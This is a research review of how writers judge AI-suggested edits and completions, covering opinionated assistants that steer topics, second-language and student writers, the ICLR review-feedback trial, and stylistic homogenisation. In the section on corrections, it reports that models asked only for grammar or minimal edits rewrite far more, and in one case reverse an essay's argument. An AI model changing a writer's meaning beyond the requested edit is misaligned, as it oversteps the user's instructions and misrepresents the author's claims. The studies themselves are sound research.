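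When participants weren't told who had written the abstracts, they made smaller changes to the AI's (245 characters on average, against 310 for the human ones). They also rated their confidence 2.34 points higher for their edited versions of the AI's abstracts. They found the AI's abstracts more readable (73 out of 100, against 68), and once the researchers took readability into account, the difference in confidence fell to 1.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

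Readability thus seems to explain about half of the extra confidence, but even that is uncertain, because the difference rose back to 2.24 points when the analysis also adjusted for gender and education. The direction of influence is also unclear, because participants rated readability after editing, and those who felt good about an abstract may have remembered it as easier to read.

The results did not justify the extra confidence. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unlike the other participants, those with doctorates made larger changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones. They may have been better at noticing problems in smoothly worded text.

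The participants were editing other people's abstracts, so they had no voice of their own to protect. They were also trying to please reviewers, so readability was a sensible guide. Someone revising their own account of a meeting might find "lengthy discussion" more readable than "a good long while" but still have less confidence in the new sentence because it no longer sounds like them.

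## Interviews, session records and surveys: the reasons writers give

Confidence ratings measure how sure writers feel but don't explain why they accepted a particular suggestion, so researchers usually ask writers for their reasons. Writers can describe concerns that the ratings don't cover, such as a deadline or a dislike of sounding like everybody else. But they can report only what they noticed and still remember, so some researchers also record the writing session and replay it to the writer afterwards.

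Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people from the US and the UK who had just written a short opinion piece on how social media affects society. Whenever a participant paused for about two seconds, GPT-3 suggested a continuation. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an assistant instructed either to praise social media or to criticise it. Participants learned about the slant only after the interview. During the interview they watched a replay of their session, which the interviewer paused at important moments to ask what they had been thinking.

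These suggestions were inline completions rather than edits to finished text, and their slant was made strong so that any influence would be easier to see. The study is therefore better evidence of how a tool can steer a writer than of how much an ordinary writing assistant does.

### Why writers accepted completions

Participants most often said they accepted a completion because they agreed with it, but the agreement could be weak. Some accepted any sentence that didn't contradict what they had planned to say, even if they would not have written it themselves. A writer who applied the same test to edits might well accept a change from "mostly agreed with" to "approved", because the two don't obviously contradict each other.

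Many participants also admired the prose. One called it "very superior" whether it was positive or negative about social media. Another said they started to believe it because the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject. That account is useful because experiments on advice offer little direct evidence that people take smooth prose as a sign of expertise, but it comes from one person and can't show how common this is.

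Participants also said they accepted suggestions because it took less effort to decide whether they agreed with a ready-made sentence than to compose one. This reason should matter less for suggested edits, because a writer who rejects an edit still has a finished sentence.

Some participants thought of the suggestions as a default that they could change later, although a suggestion entered the text only if they accepted it and disappeared when they resumed typing. People can apparently treat a suggestion as the default even when they have to act to accept it. An edit that already appears in the document as a tracked change may feel even more like the default.

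Two participants became less careful as they went along. One read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing Tab before reaching the end of the sentence. A few good suggestions are weak evidence that the next one will be good. If 80% of a tool's suggestions are good, the first four will all be good about 41% of the time.

### Why they rejected others

Participants rejected completions because they disagreed with them, the wording didn't sound like their own, the ideas were unoriginal or the suggestions interrupted them. One refused to include a claim about something they had never experienced. Another said their own life made their opinions original, whereas the AI offered only an average view. A third had no complaint about a suggestion but wanted to make the point in their own way.

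Three of the 19 found the assistant mostly intrusive. One of them, a trained writer, wanted to begin with an overview but kept receiving examples, and typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing. Edits suggested after the draft is finished should cause less of this disruption.

Rejecting a suggestion didn't always end its influence. Two participants disliked the assistant's opinion so much that they wrote counterarguments, which meant the suggestion still determined their subject. Similarly, a writer who rejects the edit "lengthy discussion" may start to worry that their own phrase, "a good long while", is too chatty and replace it with "some time". This influence wouldn't show up in a count of accepted edits.

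Participants also edited many of the completions they accepted, usually without changing the main idea. They shortened sentences, replaced "however" with "but" and added examples from their own lives. One participant did change the claim, by deleting "overall" from a sentence that called social media good for society overall, because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. Others rephrased whole sentences without changing the claim, so the number of words a writer changes is a poor guide to how carefully they judged a suggestion.

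### Feeling in control

Participants felt in control because they could reject any suggestion or revise it later. One noticed while watching the replay that they had drifted from a neutral position, but didn't mind because they could always have changed the text back. Another cited the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that the AI hadn't influenced them.

Rejecting some suggestions is only weak evidence that a writer judged the accepted ones well. The writer of the committee sentence could reject "lengthy discussion", feel discerning, and then accept "approved".

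A third participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media. The assistant kept suggesting harms, such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because they "weren't wrong". The participant could easily defend accepting each one, but never weighed the harms against the benefits they had meant to discuss. Bhat and colleagues point out that participants could accept or reject an idea but had no control over which ideas they saw.

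This kind of influence isn't always harmful. Another participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own and was glad of the suggestion. It may have served that person's aims, while the participant who had planned to write about benefits may have been drawn away from theirs.

### What the session logs show

Nineteen interviews can't show how often suggestions change what people write about, so Bhat and colleagues also used the logs of an earlier experiment with a similar task and the same two kinds of assistant. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had published that experiment in 2023 as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They found that an opinionated assistant could shift both the views people expressed and the views they reported afterwards, often without their noticing.

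People wrote without AI in 462 of the 1,291 usable logged sessions, with the positive assistant in 423 and with the critical one in 406. The researchers used language models to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness and staying in touch with friends and family.

People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote without AI, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. Writers did not choose their assistant, so these differences are good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

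The researchers also measured how closely the essays' topics matched those of the suggestions, both in the whole text and in only the words people had typed themselves.

| | Whole essay | Words the writer typed |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic frequency that the suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after seeing a suggestion on it, compared with seeing none | 4.0 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

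If 20% of people who saw no suggestion about loneliness wrote about it, odds four times as high would mean that about 50% of those who saw one did, not 80%.

The second column suggests that people went on to write about the suggested topics in their own words, as several interviewees had described. But these figures probably overstate the suggestions' influence. The assistant continued whatever the person had just written, so someone who had already started on loneliness was more likely to get a suggestion about it. People who wrote for longer also had time to see more suggestions and cover more topics. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The comparison between the groups avoids both problems, so it is the stronger evidence.

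The logs also show that considering suggestions takes time. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people without one (roughly 250 seconds against 269). Those with the assistant had a suggestion on the screen for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated that people without AI paused long enough that suggestions would have been on the screen for 72 seconds. The difference is around 40 seconds of extra pausing, about a sixth of the session, probably spent reading and judging. So these writers did not simply accept suggestions without considering them, even though the suggestions changed what many of them wrote about.

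The logs and the interviews came from different people, so the logs can't prove that any particular interviewee was wrong to feel in control. They show that a group of writers doing almost the same task moved in the direction of the assistant they happened to receive.

### Second-language writers and the AI's fluency

Checking whether they agree with a suggestion helps writers less when they aren't sure what it implies. Kim, Le and colleagues (2024), in *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, studied 22 Korean-speaking university students as they wrote an email in English. The students could select any part of their text and get four paraphrases from GPT-3. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so the study's findings about the tool are now mainly of historical interest, but the students' reasons for their choices may still apply.

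Some students wrote rough sentences on purpose and relied on an AI tool to turn them into good English. Others used it to improve sentences they had already tried to write well, which is closer to accepting a suggested edit. Many in both groups thought the AI was more fluent than they were. When they had compared paraphrases carefully and still couldn't choose, they tended to trust the software's information over their own judgement, and one explained that the AI probably understood English better.

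That belief was often reasonable. Across 112 sentences, the average number of grammatical errors fell from 0.42 in the original to 0.13 in the chosen paraphrase. But the researchers measured only grammar and fluency, not whether the paraphrase kept the student's meaning.

The tool also offered five aids for judging a paraphrase: a quality score, a translation into Korean, an explanation of its tone, example sentences from published texts, and a count of how often a phrase is used. Kim and colleagues found that students with weaker English used more of them.

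| Students' own rating of their English | Number of students | Average number of aids per request |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 5 | 2.4 |
| Intermediate | 10 | 2.0 |
| Upper intermediate | 7 | 1.2 |

The researchers interpret this as less proficient writers relying more on AI. It could also mean that these students checked more thoroughly. A student who looks at a Korean translation before accepting a sentence is deferring to the translator, but is also checking whether the sentence means the right thing. These figures don't test the confidence-gap hypothesis, because they describe how students judged suggestions, not how many they accepted.

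Students trusted the example sentences most, partly because they came from sources such as newspapers, but used them for only about 8% of requests. They used the score, which they trusted least, for about 46%. Reading examples in English took time and left students to draw their own conclusions, while the score gave an answer at a glance. When checking takes time and effort, people may settle for a check they don't fully trust.

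Some students also partly misunderstood the score. One thought it reflected correctness, but paraphrases scored higher both for keeping the meaning and for departing from the student's words and sentence structures. The same student found that accepting a paraphrase and then asking for more raised the scores, and kept going until they were above 90.

There is also plenty of evidence that the students evaluated suggestions before accepting them. Most described narrowing the four paraphrases down to a few good ones and then comparing those closely. They replaced their text with an unedited paraphrase after about 62% of requests. In other cases they edited a paraphrase, borrowed a word from one or kept their own sentence. About a third of the finished sentences went through more than one round of paraphrasing, and one went through 11.

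Some students combined parts of several suggestions. One began with "I figured out that there was a mistake" and took words from two paraphrases to produce "I discovered that there was a miscalculation." The student clearly put thought into the new sentence but still changed its meaning. A miscalculation is a particular kind of mistake, so the email now made a more specific claim than the draft had.

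### Trust or proficiency

Ranalli's *L2 student engagement with automated feedback on writing* (2021) came closer to the ordinary experience of suggested edits. Six Mandarin-speaking university students, at different levels of English writing instruction, each ran a text they had written for a course through Grammarly. Ranalli recorded their screens, then played the recordings back to them and asked why they had accepted, ignored or modified each piece of feedback.

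Ranalli found that various aspects of students' trust in Grammarly determined what they did with its feedback, whereas earlier studies had attributed better use of automated feedback to higher language proficiency. Ranalli's students also treated the feedback as proofreading rather than a chance to learn. Ranalli suggests this was because most of the feedback came with a specific correction, which left them little to work out.

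A study of six students is too small to show whether trust matters more than proficiency in general. The result differs from the chess experiments of Chong and colleagues, in which people's self-confidence drove their decisions. One possible explanation is that all six students saw themselves as learners of English and so had similar doubts about their wording. If so, differences in how they used Grammarly would mostly come from differences in how much they trusted it. Self-confidence might explain more in a more varied group of writers.

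Proficiency may also affect trust. A student with good English can recognise a wrong correction and trust the tool less next time, while a weaker student may never find out that it was wrong.

### Stakes, confidence and the kind of help

More experienced writers often describe deliberate rules about what to hand over to AI. Reza and colleagues found that the 15 writers they interviewed gave it more control when they were short of time, when the text mattered little, when they doubted their own ability and when they trusted the tool.

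How much help writers wanted, and what kind, depended on the stakes. One said they would use AI like an editor on a very important project, accepting, rejecting or revising its changes, but would let it do almost all the work on a minor email. Another was happy to let Gmail finish an email with "Yours sincerely", but noted the irony of not writing those words themselves. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that people used Claude's output unchanged less often when the stakes were high.

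But high stakes and short deadlines can have opposite effects on how carefully writers check edits. If a job application is due in an hour, its importance is a reason to check every edit, but there is little time to do so. The interviews don't establish which usually matters more. One writer said AI was especially helpful for last-minute work because it could examine the text in more detail than they could. On that view, a deadline gives writers a reason to trust the tool's judgement when they have the least time to check it.

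Self-doubt was often limited to particular skills. A hobbyist fantasy writer wanted to write all the dialogue and characters' thoughts themselves, but welcomed help with describing settings, which they considered a weakness. The same writer saw grammar and spelling as menial work that had no bearing on voice. A professional novelist disagreed, because they broke grammatical rules on purpose, for example by joining two sentences with a comma. Accepting every grammatical correction would be sensible delegation for the hobbyist, but it would undo the novelist's deliberate choices.

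Writers also trusted AI with some things and not others. One didn't believe it could judge whether a text would make sense to a particular audience, and asked colleagues and friends instead. Another distrusted its style and always found something wrong with its paragraphs. That writer felt the AI influenced their work no more than a person who had read it and given an opinion.

These writers strongly preferred suggestions to direct changes. The novelist said that a suggestion in a pop-up window would not affect their feeling of ownership, but that text inserted directly probably would. Others felt the text was theirs as long as they made the final decision.

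Writers who make the final decision on each suggestion may keep ownership of their text and still be influenced. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed also made every final decision, and some still wrote pieces they hadn't planned. Writers can reasonably care about both keeping ownership and avoiding influence, but an interface that gives them the final say guarantees only ownership.

### Students who accept everything

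Much of the evidence from 2026 is about students. Freeman's 2025 survey of 1,041 UK undergraduates, cited in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026), found that 88% had used AI for assessed work. With use this common, students differ mainly in how they respond to the tool's suggestions.

In *Exploring English for academic purposes learners' engagement with ChatGPT-4*, Du and Chen (2026) followed eight students at a private language institute in China who were revising academic writing. They recorded the students' screens, played the recordings back to them and interviewed them. Some students evaluated the feedback deliberately, while others accepted it mechanically. In an extreme case described by Tao and colleagues, students reported clicking "accept, accept" for everything ChatGPT suggested.

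The students' English ranged from upper-intermediate to advanced, and they had attended a one-hour seminar on using ChatGPT for academic writing. Knowing the language and how to use the tool didn't guarantee that a student would judge its suggestions. According to the seminar's title, generative AI had "revolutionised and transformed" this kind of writing, and this claim may have encouraged some students to trust it.

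Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, found a similar range at a Chinese university. A class of 50 first-year students each wrote an essay without AI, then revised it with a chatbot of their choice. They copied out the revised version and marked every difference from their draft in coloured pen. The researchers interviewed 18 of them and described three patterns: passive reliance, adaptive use, and a reflective pattern in which students monitored their own decisions. Some students said they had gained confidence and become more aware of their language. Others worried about relying on AI too much or losing their personal voice.

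The study shows that students in one class, with the same assignment, can behave very differently. It doesn't establish how many follow each pattern, because the researchers chose interviewees to represent three groups they had already identified from the drafts and chat records. Having to find and mark each change with coloured pens, which most chatbots don't require, may also have made students more reflective than usual.

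In a 2026 survey by Mujeeb and colleagues, cited by Tao and colleagues, 35% of 156 Pakistani students reported accepting AI suggestions for academic English without critical evaluation. That figure reflects only what students were willing to say about themselves. Even if the sample had been random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

The figure is close to one from Tao's trial, in which 31% of the students who judged each suggestion separately, without having to give reasons, accepted all eight. Both results suggest that uncritical acceptance is common among students, but the close match is probably a coincidence, because the survey figure describes a habit and the trial figure counts decisions in a single session. A student who usually accepts edits without thinking might reject one of eight, and a careful student might accept all of them during an ungraded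 exercise.

Hossain surveyed 382 undergraduates at a public university in Maryland and interviewed 14 students. Hossain divides reliance on AI into four types, according to how much control students keep over their ideas and how critically they evaluate the output.

| Type of reliance | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% |
| Instrumental | 30.9% |
| Dialogic | 30.4% |
| Dependent | 4.5% |

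Strategic users are deliberate and critical. Dialogic users may work with AI extensively and still control their own thinking, while dependent users let AI replace theirs. Hossain also describes a group, about 13%, who decline to use AI for ethical reasons.

Only about 17 of the 382 students were dependent, a much smaller share than the 35% who reported uncritical acceptance, but the two studies asked about different things in different countries. Hossain's types describe a student's whole approach to writing with AI, from generating ideas to polishing the text. A student who plans an essay independently and questions every argument the AI offers could still accept all its grammatical corrections without reading them. That student might be classed as strategic in Hossain's study and uncritical in the other.

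Students' beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how heavily they relied on it, and their knowledge of AI predicted which type they belonged to. Students who were the first in their families to attend university relied on AI more, perhaps because it replaced help that others could get elsewhere. If Hossain is right, persuading students to use AI less would not necessarily make them better at judging its suggestions.

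Some students said they depended on AI at first and used it more strategically as they gained experience. Within a few minutes, though, two of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed were reading less as their trust grew. Both accounts could be accurate, because people may relax during a run of good suggestions but become more cautious over months, once teachers or readers have pointed out some bad ones.

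### What writers can't report

Poorly worded survey questions can measure how much AI contributed to the writing instead of how good the writing is, as Hossain's did. Strategic users had the lowest scores on Hossain's measures of writing outcomes. Hossain explains that such measures typically ask whether students use AI to achieve something, so a student who rejects most of its suggestions and writes well without them gets a low score.

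Embarrassment can distort the answers too. Few students will want to admit that they accept suggestions without thinking, particularly in a study run by their own university, which would make the true share higher than 35%. The true share could also be lower, because a student who glances at each edit before accepting it may modestly describe this as not really checking.

A more basic difficulty is that people don't observe all the causes of their own decisions. The writers in the logs wrote about different topics depending on which assistant they received, but an interviewee explaining a choice would naturally mention the content of the suggestion, not the slant of the whole series. "I agreed with it" may be a true account of why somebody accepted a sentence, but it doesn't explain why the assistant suggested that sentence. Likewise, a writer can give a good reason for each decision about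 an edit without considering why the tool marked some phrases and not others.

People may also work out a reason afterwards. A replay shows writers that they accepted a sentence, but not why. They may reread the sentence, find that they agree with it and give that as the reason, when they may have accepted it because they were tired, impressed by the prose or in a hurry to finish. Accepting the sentence could even have led them to agree with it, particularly if they went on to support it with examples from their own life.

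Asking writers for their reasons as they decide makes memory less of a problem, but it doesn't guarantee a real reason. The students in Tao's trial wrote their reasons this way, and many gave one that would have fitted almost any suggestion.

Gradual changes are even harder for writers to report. Few would notice their self-efficacy falling by a tenth of a point after each message, as it did on average for the essay writers in *Authorship Drift*, or the small losses of voice that can be measured by comparing texts. One of Bhat's interviewees said that their edited version contained the same ideas as the AI's, only written differently. The interviewee was aware of their own changes to the text, but a suggestion's effect on the writer is harder to see.

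Logs have the opposite weakness, because they record what people did but not why. Suppose two people accept a suggestion to change "mostly agreed with" to "approved". One thinks it reads better, and the other has never been sure what "mostly agreed with" implies and assumes the tool's wording is correct. The first writer needs a reminder of what happened at the meeting, and the second needs an explanation of the difference between the two phrases. Their log entries are identical, so only talking to them would show which help each one needs.

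## Field trials and text comparisons: what writers take up and what it changes

In real work, people often ignore an AI's comments on their writing. One of the largest trials of such comments took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference where volunteers review submitted papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews for AI feedback.

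A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked each of these reviews an hour after it was submitted, looking for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It posted private comments on 18,946 reviews, usually three or four on each. Most of the other selected reviews needed no comments.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. They took up an estimated 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions, or about 18%. In Tao's classroom trial, by contrast, students who judged suggestions one by one accepted most of them.

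Reviewers took up the AI's suggestions in very different ways. One had complained that some theorems rested on a strong assumption. When the AI asked why that was a problem, the reviewer wrote a full paragraph citing earlier work that went beyond that assumption. Another pasted in, word for word, two questions the AI had offered as examples. A third had asked how a method performed on the language model Llama, learned that the paper already reported this, and asked about a newer version of Llama instead.

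Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The comparison covered only reviews whose writers had taken up more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Zou and Thakkar therefore generalise too far when they write, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length biases people's judgements of reviews.

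The differences between the randomly assigned groups were more modest. Reviews selected for feedback grew by an average of 21 words, and the others by 7. Replies to the selected reviews were 6% longer, which may mean that those reviews gave authors more to respond to. The share of papers accepted did not detectably change.

Nobody assessed the roughly 57,600 suggestions that reviewers passed over, so we can't tell whether the reviewers sensibly ignored mostly pedantic suggestions or neglected mostly useful advice.

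### Whether effort explains the low uptake

The ICLR system commented on reviews but did not edit them. A reviewer who agreed with a comment had to reopen the review and write the change, while ignoring the comment took no work. Students in the classroom trial only had to select a suggestion to accept it.

Some details of the trial fit an explanation based on effort. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions took up a larger share of them, and those who submitted close to the deadline revised less often. But uptake varied little with the type of suggestion. Reviewers took up 18% of requests to add specific analyses, comparisons or references, which can take considerable work, and 14% of comments on figures and formatting, and the difference was not statistically significant.

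Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* Forty said they had considered revising their reviews, and 29 did. Of the 11 who explained why they hadn't, most thought the comments were unhelpful or their review was already good enough. Only a few mentioned low motivation or a lack of time, including one who suggested it might have been laziness.

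Several interviewees called the comments generic. One said that advice to be more detailed should explain how. Another disliked being criticised after finishing a draft and said they wouldn't go back to it. One reviewer lengthened a review from about 200 words to 250 in response to the comments but still didn't think they were very useful. Chen and colleagues suggest that reviewers saw their job as judging the research and placed little value on help expressing that judgement.

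More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, which fits the idea that confident writers defer less. But the correlation was modest, and it was the only significant one among several the researchers tested. Also, 57% of survey respondents had revised, about twice the rate in the trial. Reviewers who ignored the comments out of indifference probably ignored the survey too, so the survey may understate how much effort matters.

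An even larger trial found a much smaller response. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, studied 31,020 research papers posted online in the first half of 2024. For about half of the papers, they emailed the authors a link to AI feedback, which included a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. Within a month, these authors had posted about 12.6% more revisions than the control group. Because few authors revise in any given month, this amounted to only one extra revision for every 200 papers.

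Many authors may never have opened the email, and the feedback arrived one to five months after they had posted their papers, when many had probably moved on. Neither they nor the ICLR reviewers had asked for help, whereas a person who pastes a draft into a chat window has asked for it and is still working on the text.

In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025), people shared a text editor in which AI agents replied to their comments, and they could insert a reply directly into the document. They accepted 88 replies to their own comments after an average of about two minutes, and 48 replies to somebody else's comments after an average of about an hour. The difference suggests that people deal with help they requested while they are still thinking about the problem. But the times cover only accepted suggestions, so they don't show whether people accept a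 larger share of what they request.

The need to revise by hand therefore probably explains some of the low uptake at ICLR, but less than the timing of the comments and the reviewers' low opinion of them. An Accept button also wouldn't have worked for many of the comments, because only the reviewer could supply the missing information, such as which earlier studies they had in mind. A direct test would offer everyone the same advice but give only some people a rewording they could insert with one click.

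### What writers and readers gain

Accepting a tool's corrections can bring substantial benefits. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* reports a field experiment with nearly half a million people in an online labour market. For a randomly chosen group, software marked common errors in their résumés and suggested fixes. Employers hired people in this group 8% more often than those in the control group, and at 10% higher wages.

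The 8% is a relative increase. If 50 in every 1,000 jobseekers would otherwise find work, about 54 would with the software. The résumés contained fewer errors and were easier to read. According to the study's 2023 preprint, the improvement in writing was concentrated among the weakest writers.

The researchers found no evidence that employers were less satisfied with the people they hired, as they might have been if the software had made poor workers look capable. Their explanation is that clear writing helps employers recognise ability. A badly written résumé can hide a good programmer's ability, so correcting it may also leave the employer better informed.

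This is strong evidence for accepting corrections, but weaker evidence for accepting edits that are a matter of taste. The software did not generate new prose, and few people want a distinctive voice in a résumé. Some users may also have got jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. If everyone used the software, each person's advantage would probably be smaller.

Students can also benefit, at least when a teaching assistant filters the suggestions. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial with 354 economics students, some received feedback that teaching assistants wrote without AI. Others received feedback from assistants who could adopt, edit or dismiss an AI's suggestions, and these students produced better revisions. The improvement was larger when the assistants adopted more suggestions, but they chose how many to adopt, so this pattern may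 partly reflect differences between assistants or essays.

Second-language writers have especially good reason to accept edits. The Korean students in Kim's study cut their grammatical errors by about two-thirds when they chose an AI's paraphrase. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, feedback increased revisions by about 20% among papers whose authors all worked in countries where English is not an official language, but its estimated effect on the other papers was close to zero. The researchers found little difference in language corrections and some signs of more changes to content, so the first group may have used the AI mainly in place of colleagues who could comment on a draft.

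That interpretation is tentative, because finding an effect in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. The control group also received no email, so some authors who got one may have revised only because it reminded them of their paper. Even so, a writer who gets little other criticism has more reason to consider an AI's suggestions than one with a helpful colleague.

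### People who let the model write

The drawbacks are easiest to see when people have the model do most of the work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 who could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI.

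Of the 55 people with access to the model, 28 had it generate less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it generate any. The other 27, the heavy users, were 69% more likely to write an essay that took no side than people without access. They also rated their essays as less creative and much less like their own voice.

Researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. People with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. To measure the effect of access fairly, researchers would have to compare all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other.

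Light users and the control group gave similar ratings for voice and creativity, which makes it less likely that heavy users' ratings reflect only their personalities. Because assignment was random, heavy and light users together should resemble the control group. If heavy users were simply people who always feel distant from their writing, the remaining light users should feel closer to theirs than the control group does. With groups this small, however, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. It is also to be expected that people who have a model write an essay don't recognise their voice in it.

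Heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written alone. They also reported just as much difficulty with the writing, so their satisfaction doesn't seem to have come from an easier task. They noticed that something of themselves was missing from the essays but apparently didn't mind, perhaps because they would never need them again. Their over-reliance would therefore look small if judged by regret, but large if judged by loss of voice.

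### Corrections that change the claim

Abdulhai and colleagues tested what models change when asked only to edit a finished draft. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

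The researchers asked the models for several kinds of edits, including a general revision, minimal edits and grammar corrections only. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models changed far more than the students did.

| Change from the first draft | Students' own revisions | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | 40–60% fewer | 31–56% fewer |
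| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | 57–90% more | 40–87% more |

Losing pronouns such as "I" and "we" makes an essay less personal. The models' revisions also shifted the essays in a common direction, while the direction of the students' revisions varied.

Some grammar-only edits changed what an essay claimed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's version says that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason, but it still concludes that America is not ready and drops the "perhaps". The new sentence is grammatical but no longer makes sense as an argument, and a writer checking only for errors could easily miss that.

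The expert comments given to the models may partly explain why they went beyond grammar. The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model could not follow both the comments and the instruction. But when the researchers left the comments out of requests for general and minimal edits, the models changed the essays' emotional language even more, so the comments are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

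The individual examples show that grammar edits can alter a claim, but it is less clear how often they did. To measure meaning across all the essays, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Embeddings reflect topic and wording as well as claims, so an edited essay can end up far from the original because it is more formal, even if its claims are the same.

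A second large comparison seems to contradict the first. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro to rewrite thousands of texts by people. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the models largely kept the meaning, with the original and rewritten versions scoring above 0.95 for similarity of meaning in 87% of cases.

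Both results can be true, because a text can get a high overall score even when a change to one important word has made it false. An automatic measure may well rate "The committee approved the plan" and "the committee mostly agreed with the plan" as close, since they share a subject, an object and a similar general meaning, but the difference would matter to someone who had to explain the minutes. Sourati's result suggests that rewriting rarely turns a text into one about something else, while the reversed argument about self-driving cars shows why a writer still has to check individual claims.

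Both studies also used the models' complete revisions, with no writer to reject changes, so they show what happens to a text when someone accepts every edit. A writer who reviews each edit could keep the corrected commas and undo the reversed argument, if they noticed it. Stronger models may also be better at correcting only grammar than the small ones Abdulhai's team used.

### Putting one's own style back

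A writer might accept a complete AI version and then edit it until it sounds like them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people, using tasks where personal style mattered to the participants, such as writing wedding vows or an apology letter. Each person wrote two texts alone. For four more texts, they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to reflect their own style. They were revising the tool's words, so the task resembles repairing a chatbot's full rewrite more than accepting single edits.

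The researchers measured style with software that estimates whether two texts are likely to share an author. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, and away from the AI's style by slightly less. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the AI's style than to what the same people wrote alone.

People made very individual changes. They replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", switched to British spelling, added religious language to a eulogy, or cut a flowery tribute down to "an amazing man". Some introduced what look like typing errors, which brought the text closer to their usual style. The text they left unchanged was similar from one person to the next, so a person's edited text resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's own unassisted writing.

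The writers didn't notice this gap. On average, they rated the edited texts as almost exactly as typical of their style as the texts they had written alone. When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft and 20 chose to write alone.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have overlooked the AI's habits, or the software may count features that people don't consider part of their style. The second explanation deserves weight because writers can judge what matters in their own voice better than software can, though they are less reliable judges of what readers notice. A spouse or close friend might hear something odd in a wedding vow that seemed natural to the person who wrote it, and the study didn't ask any such readers.

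The measured gap may also be too large. Each person's unassisted texts came from different tasks, so the software might have been comparing a wedding vow with an apology letter. Two short samples can't capture a person's whole style. The researchers asked for invented details to protect people's privacy, and participants might have been more particular if they had been writing to a real bride or injured friend.

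Experience may help people notice what needs changing. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, people who believed they could usually distinguish AI text from human text edited the AI's abstracts more heavily, but this relationship was no longer reliable once the researchers accounted for confidence and readability. People who used AI often, or trusted it highly, didn't edit its text any differently from others.

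### How fair trades make writing more alike

Accepting "lengthy discussion" in place of "a good long while" can be reasonable, since it makes the sentence smoother and few readers would miss the original phrase. But a popular tool may suggest the same change to thousands of other people writing about long meetings.

As an invented example, suppose that people writing alone use ten different phrases for a long discussion, all equally often. Two writers chosen at random will then use the same phrase 10% of the time. Now suppose the tool suggests "lengthy discussion" to everyone who wrote something else, and 60% of them accept. The share of reports using that phrase rises from 10% to 64%, and two random writers now match about 42% of the time, even though no writer has changed more than one phrase.

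Real models can make essays more alike without suggesting identical phrases, for instance by removing pronouns from everybody's essays and adding adjectives. Sourati's team found that rewriting reduced the variation in how complex texts were by 21–50%, according to Nature Asia.

Much of the downside of accepting an edit falls on other people. A manager has to read twenty reports that sound the same. Somebody who has always written "lengthy discussion" now sounds like the software without having accepted any edits. The writer who accepts the edit has little reason to consider these effects and may not know about them.

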